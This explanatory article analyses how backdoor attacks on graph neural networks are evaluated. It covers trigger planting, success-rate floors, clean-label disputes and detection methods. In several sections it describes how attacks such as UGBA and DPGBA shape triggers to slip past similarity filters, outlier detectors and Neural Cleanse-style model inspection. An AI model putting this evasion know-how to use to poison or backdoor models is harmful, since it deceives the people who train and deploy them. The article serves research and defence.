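# Success Rate and Detectability in Evaluating Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

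## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network, and how is one tested?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). Social networks, citation records, payment histories and molecules all have this form, and analysts use GNNs to find fake accounts, flag fraudulent transactions or predict whether a compound is toxic. A backdoor attack plants a hidden pattern, called the trigger, in the model's training data. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer wherever the trigger appears. Researchers were already studying backdoors in image classifiers widely when two groups applied the idea to graphs in 2020 and 2021, and each presented its attack as the first.

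### Graphs and message passing

Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) tests its model on citation networks including Cora, where the nodes are documents, the edges are citations, and the features record which words a document contains. Each document belongs to one of seven classes. Node classification means predicting the class of each node when only some nodes have labels. Graph classification means predicting one label for an entire graph, such as a molecule. Sometimes the same problem can be treated as either task. For example, a platform looking for fake accounts can classify single nodes in one large social network, or it can extract each account's circle of contacts as a small graph and classify that graph.

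GNNs handle both tasks by message passing. In one round, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, merges them into a single vector, and uses the result to update its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round *k* for a node *v* as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

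where *N(v)* is the set of neighbours of *v* and *h* is a node's vector, which starts out as its features. Suppose a node has three neighbours whose vectors are the single numbers 1, 1 and 4. A model that adds them up passes on 6, a model that averages them passes on 2, and a model that keeps the maximum passes on 4. A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours, so after *k* rounds a node's vector depends on everything within *k* links of it. For node classification the model reads the label off the final vector. For graph classification it first pools the vectors of all the nodes, for instance by summing them.

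Architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate the vectors of a node's neighbours and combine the result with the node's own vector. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling counts each node among its own neighbours and takes something close to an average, in which a link weighs less when the nodes at its ends have many other links. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which draws a random sample of neighbours, merges their vectors (often by averaging), and concatenates the result with the node's own vector, so that the two stay separate until a learned transformation mixes them. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu and colleagues,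 sums the neighbours' vectors, adds a multiple of the node's own vector, and passes the total through a small neural network. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it preserves how many neighbours of each sort a node has, whereas an average keeps only the proportions. These choices affect how far a few added neighbours can move a node's vector, and a backdoor on a graph relies on that movement.

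### How the attack works

The attacker first picks some training nodes, links a trigger to each one, and labels those nodes as the target class, the class they want the model to predict later. The trigger is typically a handful of new nodes with their own features. The poisoning budget caps how many training nodes the attacker may alter.

Someone else then trains the victim model on the graph, usually without knowing it is poisoned. Message passing carries the trigger's features into the vectors of the poisoned nodes. These nodes share the trigger and the target label but may have little else in common, so training pushes the model towards associating the trigger with the target class.

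After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by linking a trigger to a node whose prediction they want to control. If the attack has worked, the model assigns that node to the target class. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a social network as an example where all these steps are feasible. An attacker can attach a trigger by linking a set of fake accounts to a user, and can supply false labels because many labels for malicious users come from other users' reports. Altering the links between existing users would be harder, since the attacker does not control their accounts.

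Many attacks need false labels, but in a clean-label attack, the attacker attaches triggers only to nodes that already belong to the target class. Every label in the poisoned data is then correct, so checking the labels alone would not reveal the attack. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) develops an attack of this kind.

In the usual threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do), the attacker can see all the training data but knows nothing about the victim model, not even its architecture. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model and designs the trigger to work on it, hoping the trigger will also work on the victim model. The attacker may add triggers and labels, within the budget, before the victim model is trained, and may attach triggers to test nodes afterwards.

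In their survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, Yang, Li and Li (2024) distinguish white-box attackers, who have full access to the model and its training, from grey-box attackers, who have partial access, and black-box attackers, who see none of the model's internals. Their overview table lists the attack of Dai and colleagues as involving control over the model and the training loss as well as the data. This seems inconsistent with the threat model Dai and colleagues state. The most likely explanation is that the table refers to the surrogate model and its loss, which the attacker does control.

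A backdoor attack differs from evasion and ordinary poisoning in when it happens and what the attacker wants, two of the criteria that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses to classify attacks on machine learning. An evasion attack happens entirely at test time, when the attacker alters an input until a sound model gets it wrong. Ordinary poisoning happens before training and aims to make the model less accurate. A backdoor attack needs access both before training and at test time, and the attacker wants accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay high, because a visibly bad model might never be used.

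The original argument for backdoors over evasion was that one trigger would work on every input, without new optimisation for each target. Later attacks train a generator that produces a different trigger for each node. Each target still requires little computation, but these attacks are harder to distinguish from evasion, because a trigger optimised against a surrogate model might mislead even a model that was never trained on poisoned data.

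### Four attacks that later papers compare

Much of the experimental literature on node classification compares the same few attacks.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) designed the subgraph-based attack (SBA) in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* to show that backdoors were possible on graphs. The trigger for an image backdoor can be a patch of pixels in a fixed corner, but graphs have no corners and vary in size. SBA's trigger is a single randomly generated subgraph, the same for every input. The attacker samples some nodes in a graph and replaces the connections among them with the trigger's. Zhang and colleagues rejected using a group of nodes in which every pair is linked, because a defender could search for such groups. They designed SBA for graph classification. For node classification, Dai and colleagues attach the random subgraph to a node as new neighbours. They use two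 versions of the attack. SBA-Samp copies the trigger's features from nodes in the training graph, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution fitted to the features of real nodes.

Xi, Pang and colleagues introduced GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack) in *Graph Backdoor* (2020). They objected to fixed triggers because these ignore the differences between inputs and leave a shared pattern for a defender to find. GTA trains a generator that tailors the trigger's links and features to each input. In the original threat model, unlike the one above, an attacker releases a tampered pre-trained GNN, which a user then downloads, joins to a classifier the attacker knows nothing about, and trains further. Later papers that run "GTA" on node classification keep the idea of the generator, choose the poisoned nodes at random, and train the generator only for attack success.

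UGBA, the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack of Dai and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of earlier attacks, which needed many poisoned nodes on large graphs and used triggers that looked unlike the nodes they were attached to. Linked nodes in real networks tend to be similar, so a link between very dissimilar nodes stands out. UGBA poisons nodes that are representative of the graph instead of random ones, and it penalises the trigger generator when the nodes joined by a trigger link are less similar than a set threshold.

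*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPGBA, the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack, which addresses a gap in that similarity rule. UGBA measures cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. A trigger node's feature vector can point the same way as its neighbour's and still have far larger values than any genuine node's, which makes the trigger node an outlier. DPGBA trains its generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated trigger nodes from typical real ones, so the triggers come to resemble ordinary data. Such triggers are harder for a victim model to learn, so DPGBA adds training terms to strengthen their effect.

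### The common test

Dai and colleagues also set out a test procedure for node classification that Zhang, Lin and colleagues reused. The experimenter first removes a random 20% of the nodes from the graph. After training, the experimenter attaches triggers to half of these and counts how many the victim model assigns to the target class. The other half stay clean and are used to measure accuracy on normal inputs. The remaining 80% form the training graph, in which 10% of the nodes are labelled and another 10% are validation nodes used for tuning. On Cora, that means roughly 270 attacked nodes, 270 clean ones and a training graph of about 2,170.

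The setting is inductive because the attacker never sees the held-out nodes while designing the trigger. The model must classify nodes that were absent from training, as a social network must classify users who join later. Xi and colleagues tested GTA on nodes in the transductive setting, where the whole graph is visible from the start and only some labels are missing. They replaced 100 chosen subgraphs with triggers and counted every unlabelled node within reach of a trigger. A GTA success rate from that experiment therefore measures something different from a GTA success rate under the protocol of Dai and colleagues.

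The two later papers share several other settings. The trigger has at most three nodes, and the surrogate is a two-layer GCN. The victim is a GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT model, with five runs of each, and the headline figure averages all fifteen runs. The budgets differ, as the last two columns below show.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Poisoned nodes, Dai and colleagues | Poisoned nodes, Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
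|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 80 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 160 | 565 |

Cora and PubMed are small citation networks. Flickr links image captions that share properties. OGB-arxiv comes from the *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger graphs for comparing models, and consists of computer science papers sorted into 40 subject areas, with features that average the word vectors of each paper's title and abstract. Its nodes have 13.7 links on average, against about four in Cora, so a trigger there usually joins a more crowded neighbourhood. (Both attack papers print 1,443 features for Cora. The GCN and GAT papers give 1,433, which is probably right.)

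Most nodes in the training graph have no label, so the poisoned nodes make up a much larger share of the labeled nodes than of the whole graph. Ten poisoned nodes are under half a percent of Cora's training graph, but they add about one false label for every 20 to 30 clean ones. On OGB-arxiv, the budget of Zhang, Lin and colleagues is three and a half times that of Dai and colleagues, which matters when comparing the two papers' success rates.

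*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which proposes a defence, still uses the same basic design. It attaches trigger subgraphs to training nodes, then evaluates the model on an unseen graph containing both clean and attacked nodes.

This procedure produces two numbers, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked test nodes that the model assigns to the target class, and the clean accuracy. If both are high, the backdoor works and ordinary predictions have not suffered. Neither number measures whether a person or program inspecting the graph would have found the trigger nodes and deleted them before training. Papers usually emphasize the success rate and treat concealment as a separate claim, which they test in varying ways. Concealment may not reduce to one number either. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that attacks that leave little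 trace by one kind of measurement are often conspicuous by another. A backdoor does harm only if it works and goes unnoticed, so a high success rate alone does not show how dangerous an attack is when someone is looking for it.

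## What does the attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate has a simple formula. If *f* is the victim model, *t* is the target class, and $x_i^{+}$ is the *i*-th of *m* test inputs with its trigger attached,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{+}) = t\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the common test about 1,970 PubMed nodes receive triggers, so the 92.27% that Dai and colleagues report for UGBA on PubMed means that roughly 1,820 of them ended up in the target class. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula with all clean test graphs in the denominator. This must be a slip, because on one dataset only half the test graphs receive triggers, yet the reported rate is 78%.)

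The formula does not specify which inputs belong among the *m*. It also does not account for what the model would have predicted without the trigger, or without the poisoning. These omissions cause much of the difficulty in interpreting published success rates.

### Confidence and clean accuracy

Xi and colleagues report a companion measure, the average misclassification confidence (AMC). A classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. AMC is the mean score of the target class over the successful attacks only:

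$$\text{AMC} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_t(x_i^{+})$$

where *S* is the set of successes and $p_t$ is the score of the target class. With two classes the winner always scores at least 0.5, so AMC runs from 0.5 to 1.

Because failures are excluded from the average, a weaker attack can have a higher AMC. Xi and colleagues tested two simpler versions of GTA on a network of Bitcoin transactions, each using a single trigger for all targets. The version with a fully connected trigger succeeded 52.1% of the time with an AMC of 0.894, while the version that also optimised the trigger's links succeeded 68.6% of the time with an AMC of 0.871. Their simplified public code, *GraphBackdoor*, instead calculates average confidence as the winning class's score averaged over all tested graphs, including failures.

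A model that assigned every input to the target class would have an attack success rate of 100%, but on clean inputs it would be right only as often as the target class occurs. Papers therefore also compare the victim model's clean accuracy with that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. On PubMed, Dai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 85.06% under UGBA and 84.86% for the unpoisoned model. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the unpoisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs and "backdoor accuracy" for the victim model's, while Xi and colleagues report the difference as the clean accuracy drop, which they treat as an indicator of evasiveness.

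Overall accuracy can hide an increase in one kind of error if another kind decreases. Zhang and colleagues attacked a model that labels Twitter accounts as fake or genuine, with "genuine" as the target class. The unpoisoned model mistook 19% of the fake accounts for genuine ones. After poisoning, it mistook 28% of them even with no trigger attached, or about 22 more of the 245 fake accounts in the test set. Yet accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, about 10 of the 494 test accounts, so the poisoned model must have classified roughly a dozen more genuine accounts correctly.

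### The floor

An attack that has no effect can still have a success rate above zero. If the experimenter chose the attacked nodes at random, some of them already belong to the target class, and the model will classify most of those correctly. These count as successes, as do the few nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the target class by mistake. The success rate therefore has a baseline, *b*, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model would assign to the target class without the attack. For a reasonably accurate model, *b* is close to the target class's share of the attacked inputs.

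The correction is simple. If the attack flips a share *s* of the inputs that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the rest of the successes come free, then ASR = *b* + (1 − *b*)*s*, so

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

This assumes that the trigger never pushes an input out of the target class. With a floor of 21%, a reported 95% becomes 93.7%, while a reported 30% becomes 11.4%. The floor matters most for weak attacks, such as the baselines that a new attack is compared with, or any attack measured after a defence is applied. With two equally common classes, a reported 75% means the attack flipped only half of the inputs it needed to flip.

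Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by attaching triggers only to test graphs outside the target class. Xi and colleagues choose the smallest class as the target, to limit the effect of unbalanced classes. That keeps the possible floor low on only some of their datasets, since the smallest class holds 7% of the graphs in their fingerprint data but 48% in their set of Android apps.

Their definition of the success rate, successful trials divided by total trials, fits either way of counting. *GraphBackdoor* computes both. Its saved "asr" value covers every graph with a trigger, and its "flip_rate" leaves out graphs that began in the target class. The example command attacks a set of 2,000 molecules, 400 of them in the target class. If the test graphs have the same proportions and those in the target class stay there, an "asr" of 90% corresponds to a flip rate of 87.5%.

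### An unexplained difference on PubMed

Dai and colleagues use class 0 as the target throughout. Neither they nor Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who introduced DPGBA, report the sizes of PubMed's three classes, but class 0 probably holds about 21% of the nodes. The table below applies the correction to Dai and colleagues' PubMed results, using 21% as the floor. The defence in the last two columns removes links between dissimilar nodes and discards those nodes' labels.

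| Attack | ASR, no defence | Corrected | ASR, with defence | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 30.43% | 11.9% | 21.56% | 0.7% |
| SBA-Gen | 31.96% | 13.9% | 22.06% | 1.3% |
| GTA | 86.64% | 83.1% | 22.00% | 1.3% |
| UGBA | 92.27% | 90.2% | 93.06% | 91.2% |

Three attacks of very different strength finish within half a percentage point of each other. This suggests that the result reflects a property of the dataset, since random and optimised triggers are unlikely to survive the defence equally well. The other datasets are consistent with this. Under the same defence, the three older attacks score 16% to 18% on Cora, which has seven classes, and below 0.2% on OGB-arxiv, which has forty. They score 0.00% on Flickr, although it also has seven classes. Models on Flickr are right less than half the time, and if they almost never predict class 0, the floor is near zero whatever the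 size of the class.

Ordinary mistakes alone would not produce the 22%. Under the defence, the models misclassify about 16% of clean PubMed nodes. Even if all of these nodes came from outside class 0 and were misclassified as class 0, they would be only about 20% of the nodes outside it. So if class 0 holds about 21% of PubMed nodes, Dai and colleagues very probably counted attacked nodes that were already in class 0.

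Zhang, Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report that GTA and UGBA both fall to 0.00% on PubMed when a detector removes outlying nodes, while clean accuracy stays near 85%. But a node that has lost its trigger should return to its ordinary prediction, which for about a fifth of PubMed is class 0, the target class. Excluding nodes that belong to the target class would not explain the zeros either. About 1,560 attacked nodes would remain in each of fifteen runs, and a rate that rounds to 0.00% allows at most one of those roughly 23,000 predictions to be class 0. Models that are wrong 15% of the time are unlikely to predict class 0 so rarely.

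Zhang, Lin and colleagues most likely scored an attack as a failure whenever the detector removed the trigger, or removed the attacked node along with it. They say that they prune suspicious nodes at test time, but not how they score a target that has lost its trigger. If so, the 0.00% means that the detector caught every trigger, whereas the 22% describes what the models predicted after the defence was applied. Both results would mean that the attack failed completely. Comparing the two tables does not support the conclusion that outlier removal is a much stronger defence.

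This is an inference, because neither paper states whether its success rate counts attacked nodes that already belong to the target class. The guide published with Dai, Lin and colleagues' code lists commands for reproducing the results but does not define the success rate.

### The same trigger on an unpoisoned model

Even a corrected success rate mixes two effects. The trigger may work because the model learned to respond to it from the poisoned training data. It may also work because adding a few neighbours with unusual features would push any model's prediction towards the target class, even without poisoning. An experimenter can separate the two effects by testing the same triggers on a model trained on clean data.

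Zhang and colleagues ran this control for SBA in 2021. They used the Twitter accounts, Bitcoin transactions, which the model labels as illicit or licit, and COLLAB, where it uses researchers' networks of collaborators to assign them to one of three fields of physics. The table gives the share of test graphs from outside the target class that each model put into the target class.

| Model and input | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
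|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Clean model, with trigger | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Poisoned model, with trigger | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The top row shows that a floor remains even after the experimenter leaves out the target class. With no attack, the clean model classifies 40% of illicit Bitcoin transactions as licit. In the third row, which is the control, the trigger sends 52% of COLLAB graphs to the target class although the model has never seen a poisoned example, so poisoning adds only 23 points to reach the headline figure of 75%. If the third row serves as the floor in the correction above, the backdoor flips 55% of the remaining graphs on Bitcoin, 76% on Twitter and 48% on COLLAB. By that measure, Twitter and COLLAB differ by 28 points, although they looked much alike before.

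Zhang and colleagues attribute the third row to a loss of accuracy. Rewiring part of a graph makes the model more likely to misclassify it, and in a two-class task every error on a graph from outside the target class counts as a successful attack. On COLLAB, the target class has the most training graphs, so the model tends to predict that class when its confidence is low.

They also tried giving each graph its own random trigger, with the same number of nodes and the same expected density, instead of one fixed trigger. On the Twitter dataset, the success rate was 81% with random triggers and 82% with the fixed one. They suspect that the random triggers are similar in structure and that some may be identical. A high success rate therefore does not show that the model has learned one particular pattern that only the attacker knows.

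The control matters more for attacks that train a generator, because these are harder to distinguish from evasion. Dai and colleagues and Zhang, Lin and colleagues both train models on the clean graph, but their main results give only those models' clean accuracy. The results don't show how often UGBA's or DPGBA's triggers would have succeeded against an unpoisoned model.

Dai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that also add nodes. Against a GCN that prunes links between dissimilar nodes, both evasion attacks succeed about 77% of the time on Flickr, compared with 99.9% for UGBA. On OGB-arxiv, the rates are about 66% and 94%. The gap on OGB-arxiv is wider against GNNGuard, a model built to resist attacks, where the evasion attacks succeed about 42% of the time and UGBA 97%.

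Injected nodes can evidently fool a model often without any poisoning. The control is still needed, though, because TDGIA and AGIA design their nodes to fool an unpoisoned model, while UGBA designs its triggers against a poisoned surrogate. UGBA's triggers might do much worse than 77% on a clean model, which would be good evidence that the backdoor is real.

### Which inputs the attacker poisons and attacks

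The success rate also depends on where the experimenter puts the triggers. Zhang and colleagues normally choose at random which nodes SBA rewires, and the success rate on Twitter is then 82%. It falls to 55% when they choose the nodes with the fewest links, and to 28% when they choose a densely connected group. The victim model's accuracy on clean graphs is nearly the same in all three cases.

The choice of which training inputs to poison can matter just as much, as a dispute over clean-label attacks shows. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, inserted a fixed random subgraph into training graphs of the target class. They tested the attack on two molecular datasets, MUTAG and NCI1, and attached triggers only to test graphs outside the target class. The success rate was 85% to 98%.

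Meguro, Kato and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks* that this overestimates the attack. A model will classify some graphs with the target label as members of another class. If the attacker poisons those graphs, the model learns to link the trigger and the target label with graphs typical of the other class, just as it would if the attacker had used false labels. The attack is then no longer clean-label in any useful sense, even though the labels are correct. Meguro and colleagues therefore let the attacker poison only graphs with the target label that the attacker's own model classifies correctly. They also count a success only if a clean model classified the test graph correctly before the trigger was added, which excludes coincidental mistakes.

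Under these rules, they reran Xu and Picek's attack at the same 10% poisoning rate in a white-box setting and in a grey-box setting where the attacker knows only the training data.

| Dataset and architecture | Original result | Rerun, grey-box | Rerun, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1, GCN | 98.47% | 33.48% | 36.97% |
| NCI1, GIN | 97.62% | 37.45% | 48.29% |
| MUTAG, GCN | 87.83% | 13.11% | 18.94% |
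| MUTAG, GIN | 84.86% | 21.05% | 33.68% |

Meguro and colleagues write that the older attack's success rate stays below 50% in all cases, but they report 50.65% on DHFR, a third set of molecules.

This large fall has more than one possible cause. The stricter count explains part of it. The clean GCN misclassifies about 35% of NCI1 graphs, so if its errors fall evenly on both classes, excluding those graphs would lower a 98% success rate to about 64%. The rerun gave 33% to 37%. The rest of the fall may come from the restriction on which graphs the attacker can poison, as Meguro and colleagues believe, or from differences in training. Xu and Picek started from a pre-trained model and do not name their target class, whereas Meguro and colleagues always chose the smaller class. Rerunning the attack with one rule changed at a time would separate these causes.

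Meguro and colleagues' new attack succeeds 19% to 73% of the time in the grey-box setting, but these scores also depend on which graphs are attacked. The method attaches triggers to the graphs that the attacker's model is least sure belong outside the target class. Those are the easiest graphs to flip, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would do on a typical graph. Meguro and colleagues also suggest that the grey-box attack sometimes beats the white-box one because the victim model had already misclassified some of the attacked graphs. But their stricter count should have kept such graphs out of the successes.

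## What does it mean for a backdoor to be hard to detect?

Papers on graph backdoors call an attack stealthy, evasive or unnoticeable for at least seven different reasons. Each corresponds to a different check a defender might run, and an attack can pass one check and fail another. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, write that there is "no common metric for evaluating the stealthiness of a backdoor". They argue that their attack is stealthy because it changes no labels, adds no nodes or links, and survives a defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes. Only the last reason is an experimental result. Image researchers have the same difficulty. In October 2026, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* still described stealthiness as "inconsistently defined and measured".

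| What "stealthy" means | Usual measure | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions stay accurate | Clean accuracy drop | A user who tests the model on trusted data |
| The graph keeps its overall shape | Change in average degree, eccentricity or algebraic connectivity | An analyst who compares summary statistics |
| The attacker alters few inputs | Poisoning budget | A reviewer who reads a random sample of the training data |
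| All labels are correct | Whether the attacker relabels anything | An annotator who rechecks labels |
| A trigger resembles the node it joins | Cosine similarity across the link | A filter that cuts links between dissimilar nodes |
| A trigger resembles ordinary data | Anomaly score below a threshold | An outlier detector run over all nodes |
| The trained model looks clean | Cost of pushing inputs into each class | Someone who has the model but not its training data |

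These defenders differ in what they can inspect. A bank that trains its own fraud model can examine every training node, but a company that downloads a trained model may have only the model.

### Accuracy, budget and labels

The most common measure is the clean accuracy drop. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure evasiveness, but also tests two defences. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, 2025) treats a smaller drop as greater stealth, and says that a negative drop increases stealth further.

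Such small differences may mean very little. Sun and Dai's smallest dataset has 306 molecules. The accuracies they report for GCN models on it match whole numbers of correct predictions out of 310, the total that five runs on 62 test molecules would give. If the accuracies were calculated that way, a reported drop of −0.64 points, which is a gain in accuracy, amounts to two more correct predictions across all five runs.

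A user who downloads a model also needs something to compare its accuracy with, and has only the advertised accuracy, not a clean copy. Xi and colleagues note that an attacker can retrain the released model's classifier until the model's accuracy matches the advertised figure.

Overall accuracy can also hide errors on the inputs the attacker cares about, as it did with the fake Twitter accounts that a poisoned model accepted even without a trigger. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measures these errors directly in models that name the relations between objects in an image. It reports how often the model assigns the attacker's chosen relation to the targeted pairs of objects in clean images, where that relation is wrong, and subtracts this rate from the attack success rate.

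A small poisoning budget makes the attack harder to detect for a reviewer who reads a sample of the training data, but how much harder depends on the size of the dataset. Cora's training graph has 220 to 280 labelled nodes, depending on how one reads the protocol, and ten of them are poisoned. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has roughly a 90% chance of including at least one poisoned node. With thousands of labelled nodes, a sample of 50 would usually miss all ten.

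A clean-label attack can get past a reviewer who checks only labels, but the triggers remain in the data. Sun and Dai's trigger is a type of node that already occurs in the dataset, such as a particular atom. They choose the type with the least total importance in graphs outside the target class and swap it into graphs of the target class. On their AIDS data (molecules tested against HIV), a 3% poisoning rate alters 48 of 1,600 training graphs. All 48 are in the target class, which has only about 320 training graphs, so the attacker has altered 15% of that class. A defender who counted atom types in each class might notice the surplus of the trigger atom.

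### Changes to the shape of the graph

Xi and colleagues also measured how much GTA, their attack with a tailored trigger for each graph, changes the graph's average degree, eccentricity and algebraic connectivity. A node's degree is its number of links, and its eccentricity is the length of the shortest path to the node farthest from it. Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix that has each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for every link. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and generally rises as the graph becomes harder to cut in two.

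The table compares GTA with the simplest baseline, a single fully connected trigger for all graphs. In each case the attacker has access to 1% of the data.

| Graphs | Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy drop | Change in average degree | Change in eccentricity | Change in algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Fixed trigger | 87.2% | 1.8% | 0.00056 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Windows programs | GTA | 100% | 0.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
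| AIDS molecules | Fixed trigger | 89.4% | 1.7% | 0.016 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| AIDS molecules | GTA | 98.0% | 1.4% | 0.0076 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Toxicant molecules | Fixed trigger | 80.2% | 0.6% | 0.014 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Toxicant molecules | GTA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0069 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

GTA changes the structure less than the fixed trigger and succeeds more often. Both attacks make small changes, partly because each one replaces three nodes with a trigger of the same size and picks the part of the graph that most resembles the trigger. Three nodes are 0.5% of the average Windows program, which has 606 nodes, and 19% of the average AIDS molecule, which has about 16. The low figures for Windows programs are probably due more to the size of the graphs than to how well the attacks hide the trigger.

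Adding one link to a typical AIDS molecule raises its average degree by about 0.13, so a mean change of 0.0076 corresponds to one net link in every 17 molecules. GTA must therefore either rewire very little or remove about as many links as it adds. The statistics also ignore node features, so in these experiments GTA can rewrite every feature of the trigger nodes without changing any of the three.

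The statistics measure how much the attacker changed a graph, not how easily a defender would notice. Each one compares a graph with its own clean version, which the defender does not have. To use eccentricity as a warning sign, the defender would need to know whether a molecule's value is unusual among molecules in general.

For node classification, Xi and colleagues report only the drop in clean accuracy, which is 0.9% on Bitcoin transactions and 2.4% on a network of Facebook pages. Averages over the whole graph would help little in detecting triggers anyway. If Cora's training graph keeps about 3,470 links, adding ten triggers with three nodes and four links each changes the average degree from 3.21 to 3.20, however strange the individual trigger nodes look.

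### Similar to a neighbour, or similar to ordinary data

The similarity rule in UGBA, the attack by Dai and colleagues, addresses one filter, which cuts links between nodes whose features point in different directions. An example from Dong and colleagues shows how narrow this check is. In their citation network, each feature records whether an article contains a keyword, so every value must be 0 or 1. Their method first sets three of a node's features to their average, 0.67, and then raises them to 1, because 0.67 is impossible in such data. The cosine similarity between the altered node and the original is 0.8165 in both cases, since scaling a vector does not change its direction. A similarity filter would therefore treat the two versions alike, while a simple check of data types would catch the first.

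Zhang, Lin and colleagues set a different condition for DPGBA, their attack with triggers that resemble ordinary data. They train an outlier detector on the poisoned graph and require each trigger's anomaly score to fall below a threshold. The detector they use for their tests, DOMINANT, compresses the graph's features and links and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs common patterns better than rare ones, so a large reconstruction error marks a node as unusual. A trigger is therefore "in-distribution" only relative to a particular detector and threshold, and a detector trained on other properties of the graph could rank the same nodes differently.

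A trigger can also escape detection because it is weak, so a low detection rate means little without the attack's success rate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that their detector did not flag SBA's random triggers on PubMed, but those triggers rarely worked. An unconstrained generator tends to produce unusual triggers because they are easier to learn, so in this case a higher success rate tends to come with easier detection.

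### Inspecting the finished model

A defender who has only the trained model can look for traces of the backdoor in it. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign inputs from all other classes to that class. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so the change needed for that class should be unusually small.

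Xi and colleagues adapted the method to graphs. The change is now the replacement of a subgraph *g* with a trigger $g_t$, and its cost Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the nodes' feature vectors, which here include their links. The minimum perturbation cost for class *y* is

$$\text{MPC}(y) = \min_{g_t} \sum_{G \notin y} \ \min_{g \subset G} \Delta(g_t, g)$$

subject to the model assigning every altered graph to *y*. They ran the search on 100 molecules from each of the two classes in the Toxicant data, for a clean model and three backdoored ones. One backdoored model had the fixed fully connected trigger, one had a fixed trigger with optimised links and features, and one had GTA. They tried three kinds of search, which differed in how far the trigger could adapt to each graph.

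They then used a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, to compare the effort needed to reach the target class with the effort needed to reach the other class. The null hypothesis was that the target class takes less effort to reach, as it would with a backdoor, so a small p-value is evidence against a backdoor.

| Trigger used in the search | Clean model | Fixed, fully connected | Fixed, optimised | GTA |
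|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same links and features for all graphs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same links, features adapted to each graph | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Links and features adapted to each graph | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

By this test, the GTA model looks like the clean one in all three searches, while the models with fixed triggers still look suspicious. Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA escapes detection because Neural Cleanse looks for one shortcut shared by all inputs, whereas GTA may give each graph its own. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the third search allows a different trigger for each graph and still does not flag GTA. A more flexible search also finds smaller changes that alter the clean model's predictions, which may make a real backdoor harder to detect.

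The tiny p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Because the null hypothesis is that a backdoor exists, the large p-values only show a lack of evidence against one. The test also used a single model of each kind, so it does not measure how often clean models would look suspicious. Xi and colleagues also knew which class was the target, whereas a defender would have to test both. The clean model's low p-values indicate that the other class is easier to reach, so testing that class would probably have made the clean model look suspicious.

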